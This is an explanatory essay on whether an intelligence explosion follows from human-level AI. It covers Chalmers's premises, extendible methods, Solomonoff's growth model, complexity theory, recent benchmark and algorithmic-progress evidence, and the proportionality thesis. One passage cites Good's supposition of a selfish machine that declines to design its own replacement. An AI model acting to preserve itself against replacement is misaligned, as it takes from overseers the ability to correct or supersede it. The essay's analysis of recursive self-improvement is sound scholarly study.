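# Does an intelligence explosion follow from human-level AI? Chalmers's argument, extendible methods and the objection from P≠NP

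## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design more intelligent successors, which do the same in turn, until the latest generation is far more intelligent than any human. Many writers call this event the singularity, a word they also use more loosely for accelerating technological change. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (cited in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that one of Chalmers's steps fails if P≠NP, a conjecture in the theory of computation,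 is true.

### Good's argument

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) presented the idea as a series of engineering steps. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, Good expected "explosive" progress in science, far faster than any science had ever known. He guessed the date would be 1978.

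Good published the widely quoted version of the argument three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and Chalmers starts from the passage that explains why. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

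Chalmers adds the step that leads to an explosion rather than a single jump. Suppose that humans design the first machine that is more intelligent than they are. That machine is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

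Good's definition implies that the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human, because the machine is better than any human at everything intellectual. But the second machine might still be no better a designer than the first, or not better by enough to keep the series going. The argument therefore also needs a general link between intelligence and design ability, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

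Good anticipated some ways the series might stop. In the 1962 paper, he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. An editor of the volume noted that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

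### The speed explosion

People often confuse Good's idea with the speed explosion, in which machines become faster but not more intelligent. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, put the argument in this form in 1996.

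Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a related model with equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 for the human community at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

- dc/dt = R·x (the community grows with spending and with what the money buys);
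- d(ln x)/dt = A·c (the proportional improvement in computing per dollar depends on how many researchers work on it).

Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, chose A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he took it to be doing in 1985. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The growth of c depends on its own square, and for any positive R this makes c infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (R = 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal in capacity to the whole human community.)

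Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations predicted. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and here the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Successive technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had kept costs falling, but his expectation that undiscovered technologies would do the same was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within about eleven years. His argument is a slightly odd source for a speed explosion, because it describes growth in the number of researchers, each of whom could stay as fast and as clever as before. Chalmers credits him with the speed argument but notes that he also describes what one might call a population explosion.

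The economist Robin Hanson (1996) soon replied to Yudkowsky's version on the Extropians mailing list. He pointed out that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of the researchers' own thinking time. The second point is the more damaging, because if chip research also depends on factories, experiments or money, faster thinking speeds up only part of it. A later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, considers how much faster chips would improve if Intel's engineers had much faster computers, and gives "not all that much" as the expected answer, perhaps a doubling every seventeen months instead of eighteen. The engineers in that example are human, though, and only their tools get faster. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing the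 argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers holds that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, but that they would reinforce each other. If each machine could, within two subjective years, produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continued without limit, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years. He notes that physics forbids this, but human brains seem unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so large increases would still be possible. His own argument concerns only intelligence. He stipulates that running faster does not in itself make a system more intelligent, and he uses fast hardware only to support the claim that the later steps would follow quickly.

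### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers begins by defining three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead describe the end point of an explosion as systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", which compares the machines with all humans together rather than with the most intelligent individual.

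The argument then runs as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises, in order, the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. The conclusion follows logically from them, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. He supports the extension premise by claiming that people will produce AI by an "extendible method", roughly one that they can easily improve. He supports the amplification premise with Good's reasoning.

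The argument's time terms are looser than the word "explosion" suggests, because Chalmers chose conservative values. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought software was the main bottleneck. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought "within years" was not unreasonable for each of the later steps.

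Chalmers's generous definitions make the premises easier to defend but weaken the argument's conclusion. Suppose AI+ arrives thirty years after human-level AI, and superintelligence thirty years after that. Both conditional premises would be true on these definitions, yet few people would call sixty years of steady improvement an explosion. A critic who denies only that the change would take months or a few years can accept this version of the argument.

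### What "absent defeaters" excludes

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He assumes that a system will use a capacity if it is motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable, so defeaters can be motivational or situational. An example of a motivational defeater is that people, or their artificial successors, might decide that superintelligence would be bad and stop working on it. Another is Good's selfish machine, which prefers not to design its own replacement. Situational defeaters include a nuclear war that sets technology back a long way, or a government that shuts the research down.

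In "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence", defeaters are only obstacles to *using* a capacity. If they included anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would amount to "superintelligence will come unless something stops it", which is almost empty. Under the narrower definition, a counterexample is possible. Imagine a world with no war, no ban and no lack of will, in which AI+ systems work for centuries on designing better successors and fail because the problem is too hard for them. That world contains neither a defeater nor superintelligence, so it would show Chalmers's conclusion to be false. Objections about the difficulty of the design problem, including those from computational complexity, therefore count fully against the argument.

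Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources is a grey area. It can be seen as an unfavourable circumstance that keeps a system from using its abilities, or as a sign that the system never had the ability. He says the difference will not matter much for his purposes. It matters more for anyone who thinks AI research will run short of computing power, because the shortage would refute the argument only if it counted as a lack of ability.

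### Granting human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such a simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

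Both arguments have opponents. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied, on different grounds, that a computer could match human thought. Chalmers answers that nothing in the argument requires an AI to be a conventional computer, or even a computer. If brains exploit special quantum processes, as Penrose holds, he argues that engineers could build machines that exploit them too. He takes more seriously the possibility that behaviour is driven by some non-physical process that cannot be copied, though he sees little evidence for one. Critics of the evolutionary argument might also reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers also concedes that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard, and that optimistic predictions had repeatedly ended in disappointment.

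We can ask whether an intelligence explosion *follows* from human-level AI without settling any of this, because that question takes the equivalence premise as given and depends on extension and amplification. But how people reach human-level AI may still affect how easily they can go beyond it. A faithful copy of a brain, for example, is a less obvious starting point for improvement than a learning algorithm.

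### Measuring and comparing intelligence

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument does not depend on settling that dispute, because he stipulates that intelligence here means behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour is a system's physical outputs. A machine that produces better chip designs and learning algorithms than any human therefore counts as more intelligent in the relevant respect, whether or not it is conscious. This definition seems right for the question, because the designs drive the explosion, and they work equally well whether or not the designer has a mind.

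A second assumption, that the intelligence of different systems can be compared on a single scale, is harder to avoid. The labels AI+ and AI++ require such a comparison, and Chalmers provisionally assumes a measure that assigns a value to any system. Psychologists have some reason to use such a measure for humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it is far from clear that this pattern extends to machines. An artificial system might be superb at programming and poor at planning, in which case there may be no answer to whether it is "more intelligent than the most intelligent human".

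Chalmers avoids the need for a universal scale of intelligence by restating the argument in terms of a capacity, G, for which increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with more G. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, then, absent defeaters, G will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises reliably with it. But an explosion in programming ability would support conclusions about science, persuasion or wisdom only so far as these rise with programming ability in the systems concerned, which has to be shown separately for each.

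### Polynomial time, NP and P≠NP

McDermott's objection comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A "problem" in this field is a general question with infinitely many instances. For example, "is 91 prime?" is one instance of the problem "is this number prime?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists rate an algorithm by its worst case, which is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. They then consider how this number grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

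An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the input, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. Euclid's algorithm, which determines whether two numbers share a common factor, runs in polynomial time and needs at most about five division steps for each decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by testing every smaller number, runs in exponential time, roughly doubling with each extra binary digit. At one test per second, trial division of a 60-digit binary number can take longer than the age of the universe.

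P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists treat these as roughly the problems that are solvable in practice. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. NP stands for "non-deterministic polynomial time", after an idealised machine that can guess a solution and then check it. Every problem in P is also in NP.

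The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula, built from variables that can each be true or false, has a setting of those variables that makes the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not-A or C) and (not-B or not-C)" is true when A and C are true and B is false, which is quick to confirm by checking each bracket. Finding such a setting can be much harder. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

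SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The algorithm would carry over because a computer can quickly translate any instance of an NP problem into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when the instance has a solution. Many practical problems are also NP-complete, including the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether some tour of a list of cities stays within a given total distance, so a fast general method for any one of them would provide one for all the others.

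P≠NP is the conjecture that no such method exists. Nobody has proved it, though most computer scientists believe it. It is narrower than the slogan "hard problems stay hard". First, it concerns exact solutions, so it does not by itself exclude a fast method that finds a tour within a few per cent of the shortest, although theorists have shown that for some problems no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation if P≠NP. Second, it concerns methods that are fast on all instances, so there could still be an algorithm that deals quickly with nearly every formula an engineer meets and is slow only on a few contrived ones. Third, it concerns how running time grows as instances get larger without limit, so for any fixed maximum size, however large, it does not by itself exclude a program that solves every instance up to that size in an acceptable time.

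## What is an extendible method, and how far must it extend?

Chalmers's case for the extension premise, that AI will soon lead to AI+, starts from the fact that better computational products soon make existing ones obsolete. He expects the same to happen to the first human-level AI. His argument for this relies on the word "extendible", and his dispute with McDermott is largely about how strong a meaning the word must have.

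### The argument line by line

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI will soon lead to AI+.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". The method is a way of making AI, not the AI itself. In machine learning, for example, the method consists of a learning algorithm, training data and a training process, and the trained system is the product. The argument therefore requires no assumption about what the first AI can do. Human engineers could do all the extending, and the argument needs machines that design machines only at the amplification premise.

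Chalmers says that premises 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition. Premise 2 does, or nearly does, because if people can easily improve a method, they should be able to do so within decades, which is all that "soon" means here. Premise 3 nearly follows too, since extending the method yields more intelligent systems by definition. But there is an important gap, because these systems only have to be more intelligent than the ones the method produced before, while AI+ has to be more intelligent than every human.

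The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is a prediction about how people will build human-level AI. Since no definition can make it true, Chalmers defends it by looking at particular methods.

### Which methods can people extend?

Biological reproduction is the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, and Chalmers says it is not obviously extendible. Parents cannot have more intelligent children by becoming better at conceiving them. Genetic engineering may change this, but the example shows that a method can reliably produce intelligence without offering a way to produce greater intelligence.

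Brain emulation has a similar problem. A crude emulation becomes more capable as engineers make it more faithful, but only until it matches the brain they copied. A perfect emulation of the most intelligent person alive would only equal that person, and AI+ has to surpass them. Engineers who started from that brain would need only a small further improvement, but if they started from an average brain, they would first have to improve it through the upper half of the human range.

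Chalmers thinks that three other methods are probably extendible:

- **Direct programming.** Programmers who write an AI by hand can probably improve it, as they can improve almost every program that anyone has written.
- **Machine learning.** Researchers can probably improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process.
- **Artificial evolution.** Here a computer varies a population of programs and keeps the best, and researchers can probably improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

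The argument about direct programming is the weakest of these, because people improve most programs in ways that have little to do with intelligence. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can become faster, smaller and easier to maintain, but it can't play any better. The history of software shows that programs can be improved in *some* respect, but premise 1 requires improvement in intelligence. Machine learning is a better case, since improving a learning algorithm usually makes it produce systems that do more.

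McDermott doubted all three. Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction*, his guide to the journal symposium on Chalmers's article, that McDermott also doubted that hardware was extendible, because he thought breakthroughs in hardware design were discontinuous and unpredictable. These doubts don't depend on McDermott's theorem about P≠NP. The doubt about hardware is a limited problem for Chalmers, who thinks software is the main bottleneck and does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. It would be a bigger problem if the only practical way to extend a learning process were to give it much more computing power.

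Chalmers argues that even if people first reach AI by a method they cannot extend, that method would probably help them find an extendible one soon after. With brain emulation, for example, emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or work in large clusters, engineers could modify the emulations, and scientists could use them to learn how thinking works.

The fallback weakens Premise 1, which is that people will have produced AI by an extendible method. It requires only that such a method be available soon after AI exists, which is easier to defend and still supports the conclusion. Chalmers also says that, if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it by learning or evolution. That does not establish even the weaker claim, because a possible method may take centuries to find. If emulation came first, the argument would depend on how much the emulations helped to find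 an extendible method.

Enhancing human brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants might also lead to AI+ without extending any method of making AI. Chalmers defines human-level intelligence by present-day standards and counts people with implants as artificial, so a person with implants who was sufficiently enhanced would be an AI+. He suspects that enhancement built on a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

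### Four readings of "extendible"

"Extendible" can mean at least four things:

1. **Improvable once.** People can easily improve the method and get a system more intelligent than the last.
2. **Improvable enough to reach AI+.** Some finite number of improvements yields a system more intelligent than any human.
3. **Improvable all the way to AI++.** The same method, with enough improvements, yields superintelligence.
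4. **Improvable without limit.** People can improve the method again and again for ever, which makes it indefinitely extendible.

The extension premise requires only a method that people can improve enough to reach AI+, because its conclusion is just that AI+ will exist. When McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough". He added that he did not expect any single method to lead from AI to AI++, since more intelligent systems would keep inventing new methods. Similarly, aircraft designers improved propellers for decades and then made further progress by switching to jets, so they did not need a propeller they could improve indefinitely.

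But the definition in Chalmers's article is weaker than the premise requires. On a literal reading, a method is extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, so one modest improvement would be enough.

### From "more intelligent" to AI+

Suppose that on an arbitrary scale of intelligence, the average person, Chalmers's standard for AI, scores 100, and the most intelligent person, whom AI+ must surpass, scores 200. The first AI scores 100. Engineers improve the method and gain 20 points, then 10, then 5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The total gain is 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40, so the systems approach 140 but never pass it. Each improvement may be easy, and each yields a more intelligent system, so the method meets the definition of an extendible method even though it never yields AI+.

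An endless series of improvements is not enough either, because the gains may shrink too quickly, as they do in the series above. If the first gain is 20 points and each later gain is k times the one before, the total gain is 20/(1 − k), which exceeds the required 100 points only when k is greater than 0.8. With k = 0.9, for instance, the seventh improvement takes the systems to about 204.

The numbers 140 and 200 are arbitrary, and someone could redraw the scale so that the gains looked constant. That would not make the premise true, because whether a system counts as AI+ depends only on how it ranks. If the best system the method can produce ranks below the most intelligent human on one scale, it ranks below on every scale that preserves the order.

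So premise 3 does not quite follow from the definition. One repair is to call a method extendible only if people can easily improve it until it yields AI+. Another is to require every improvement to add at least some fixed amount, as Chalmers does in his separate argument for the amplification premise. With gains of at least 20 points, six improvements would be enough. Either repair makes premise 3 true but premise 1 harder to establish, because Chalmers would have to show that programs and learning algorithms can be improved enough to reach AI+.

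Chalmers does argue for this, but in reply to a slightly different objection. An opponent might claim that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that they are at a local maximum, from which no easy path leads upwards, or that the limits on people's ability to create intelligence lie exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds all three claims implausible. It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper bound of possible intelligence, and a local maximum is unlikely when a design can vary in so many ways.

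I find this persuasive against a ceiling at one exact point, but the premise would fail if the ceiling lay anywhere between the average human and the most intelligent one. A ceiling somewhere in that range would be less of a coincidence, and it might even have a cause. A system that learned purely by imitating human writing could level off in the human range because its examples came from there. Methods that reward a system for correct answers, whether or not a human could have produced them, would not have that particular limit. We therefore need evidence to tell how far real methods extend.

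### Has machine learning been extendible?

Machine learning has been extendible in the sense that it could be improved more than once. One example is progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

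The first and last figures come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the benchmark. Errors can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the older scores may be too low. If, pessimistically, 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were unanswerable, the 5% at launch would correspond to about 9% of the answerable problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to about 66%. Corrections could explain a good part of the last jump, but not the whole rise.

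OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. If this access had inflated its scores, its models should have done better on those problems than on the ones Epoch held back. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. This suggests that access didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of GPT-6 Astra.

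A score that goes from 5% to 97.6% still says little about how much more *capable* the systems became. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the relation as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is a system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is larger when the problems are closer together in difficulty. The curve is S-shaped. A system far below the benchmark's difficulty scores almost nothing, one at that difficulty scores 50%, and one far above scores almost 100%. On this formula, moving from 5% to 97.6% means that a(C − D) rises by about 6.6. If a is large, a small gain in capability is enough to do that. And once systems are near 100%, the benchmark can hardly register further gains.

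To get round this, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which puts all the models on one scale. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Progress was roughly linear over the period, with no sign of gains halving at each step.

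This is the most relevant evidence for whether machine learning is extendible enough, but it has two weaknesses. The scale doesn't mark the level of the average human or the most intelligent one, so we can't use it to tell how much further the line must go. It also combines different abilities into a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Newer systems are also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on an index built in the same way, and first in mathematics, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

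### Better methods or more computing power?

The people who built these systems also used far more computing power over time. Both kinds of change can count as extending a method, since Chalmers speaks of improving the learning algorithm and extending the learning process. But a better algorithm is easy to reuse, whereas an extension that multiplies the computing bill by ten each time fairly soon stops being easy to repeat.

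Researchers separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power by asking how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same capability. If a new algorithm needs a third of the computation, its efficiency gain is 3×. Multiplying this gain by the computing power used gives the "effective compute". A developer with algorithms three times as efficient and four times the computing power has twelve times the effective compute.

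In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. Two of the studies he lists give 3× a year, Ho and colleagues' main method gives 6×, and another study gives a median of 16×. His own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running models, rather than training them, falls about 3× a year after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

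The estimates vary so much partly because they rest on few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair would give an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, in a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it supports a gain of several times a year, which seems a fair reading.

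Even a precise figure would not show whether methods are extendible, because it measures how little computation developers need to repeat a capability, while the extension premise concerns reaching a new one. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This large gain in efficiency did not extend capabilities beyond those of the larger model.

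GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make a more useful comparison. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI took a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about a year's normal progress. Better methods must account for much of that gain. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5's score comes from a setting that lets the model reason for longer, which uses more computation for each answer.

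Over a longer period, growth in computing power seems to have mattered more than efficiency gains, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded for the previous decade. The two may also be hard to separate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct the sources of past efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attribute 88% of them, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

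In their experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 10²³ operations, the extrapolated efficiency gain from all the changes exceeds 20,000-fold. If this is right, much of the apparently steady improvement in methods comes from a couple of good ideas whose benefits grow with computation. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest figures are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks that better training data explains a large share of recent progress instead, partly because capabilities kept rising over the preceding year without much growth in training computation.

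### Are present systems human-level?

How the record of machine learning bears on the extension premise depends on whether the first AI, in Chalmers's sense, already exists, which is disputed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model in effect matches humans on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. The model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

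OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on this test, using a set-up with features it had designed to manage the model's context. The foundation measured 62.7% on its standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical post on noze's company blog, adds that OpenAI's own tables place the model fourth on one general index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark.

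If no system is yet as intelligent as an average human, the record so far is of researchers extending a method that has not yet produced AI, and the extension premise requires them to keep extending it after it does. If AI has already arrived, the premise implies that AI+ will follow within decades. In mathematics, most of the relevant extension may already have happened. An average person would be unlikely to solve any Tier 4 problem, so even the 5% score at launch was above the average human level. It is much less clear whether the same methods will take systems past the best humans at everything else that counts as intelligence.

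## How does the argument get from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence?

Suppose people build AI+, an AI more intelligent than the best humans, by extending a method or in some other way. The amplification premise is that AI++, or superintelligence, will soon follow, absent defeaters. Chalmers supports this premise with a proof by mathematical induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next.

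### The chain of designers

Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator, human or artificial, "AI₀". The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and he counts one system as *significantly* more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. From then on, each AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ has created and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument is:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
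2. For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 relies on definitions under which AIₙ is more intelligent than its creator and systems use their capacity to create intelligent systems unless a defeater stops them. It also relies on one substantive claim, that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then AIₙ can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

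Suppose AI₀ scores 100 points on some intelligence scale and AI₁ scores 110, so that δ is 10. Because AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, the claim implies that AI₁ can create a system at least 10 points above anything AI₀ can create. AI₀ created AI₁, which has 110 points, so AI₁ can create a system with at least 120, which is AI₂. The same reasoning applied to AI₁ and AI₂ gives an AI₃ with at least 130.

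This step depends only on how intelligent a system AI₁ can create, by whatever method. As Chalmers points out in his reply to McDermott, it does not rely on extendible methods. A critic who showed that no method is extendible would still have to show that better designers cannot keep finding new methods.

Chalmers notes that the chain could also start with a system well below human level instead of AI+, if that system could design a significantly better successor and the successor could do the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, is a theoretical example, though nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote. Chalmers thought humans were still the clearest example of a system able to start the chain.

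### The proportionality thesis

Premise 2 assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his reply to the 26 commentaries on his article, he states it more exactly: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He regards the thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries focused on it.

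A parody that Chalmers heard at a discussion in Berkeley shows how much the argument depends on the proportionality thesis. A teacher in the audience suggested that Good's reasoning might apply equally well to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish an explosion. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody needs to believe that proportionality holds for designing AI but fails for teaching.

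The word "always" makes the thesis stronger than it has to be. Chalmers suggests three ways of weakening it:

- It can apply only to systems with some property φ, provided that people can produce an AI+ with φ and that every system in the chain can produce a successor with φ.
- It can hold for one particular value of δ.
- It can hold for a limited number of generations, say 100, provided that so many increases of δ are enough for superintelligence.

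The last of these answers the objection that nothing improves for ever, because a limit on intelligence would not matter if it lay above AI++. The first helps the argument less than it seems to, because each generation must pass the property on to the next. If φ is "is a neural network", and the fifth generation's best available successor is some other kind of system, we can no longer use proportionality among neural networks to predict what happens next.

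### Constant gains and shrinking gains

Premise 3 looks safe because equal steps eventually cover any finite distance. Chalmers still considers the objection that no number of increases of δ would add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. He responds by treating δ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The number of generations needed is then log 100 / log δ, rounded up. With gains of 10% (δ = 1.1), this is 49, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

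| Gain per generation | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 463 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 20% | 26 |
| 50% | 12 |

A limit of 100 generations therefore allows gains as small as about 4.7% each, as long as the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

If the increases shrink, intelligence can level off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then approaches about 1.21 times its starting level (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), and the first three generations provide 18 of the 21 percentage points of growth.

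McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which rule out such a series by requiring every AIₙ₊₁ to be ahead of its creator by at least δ.

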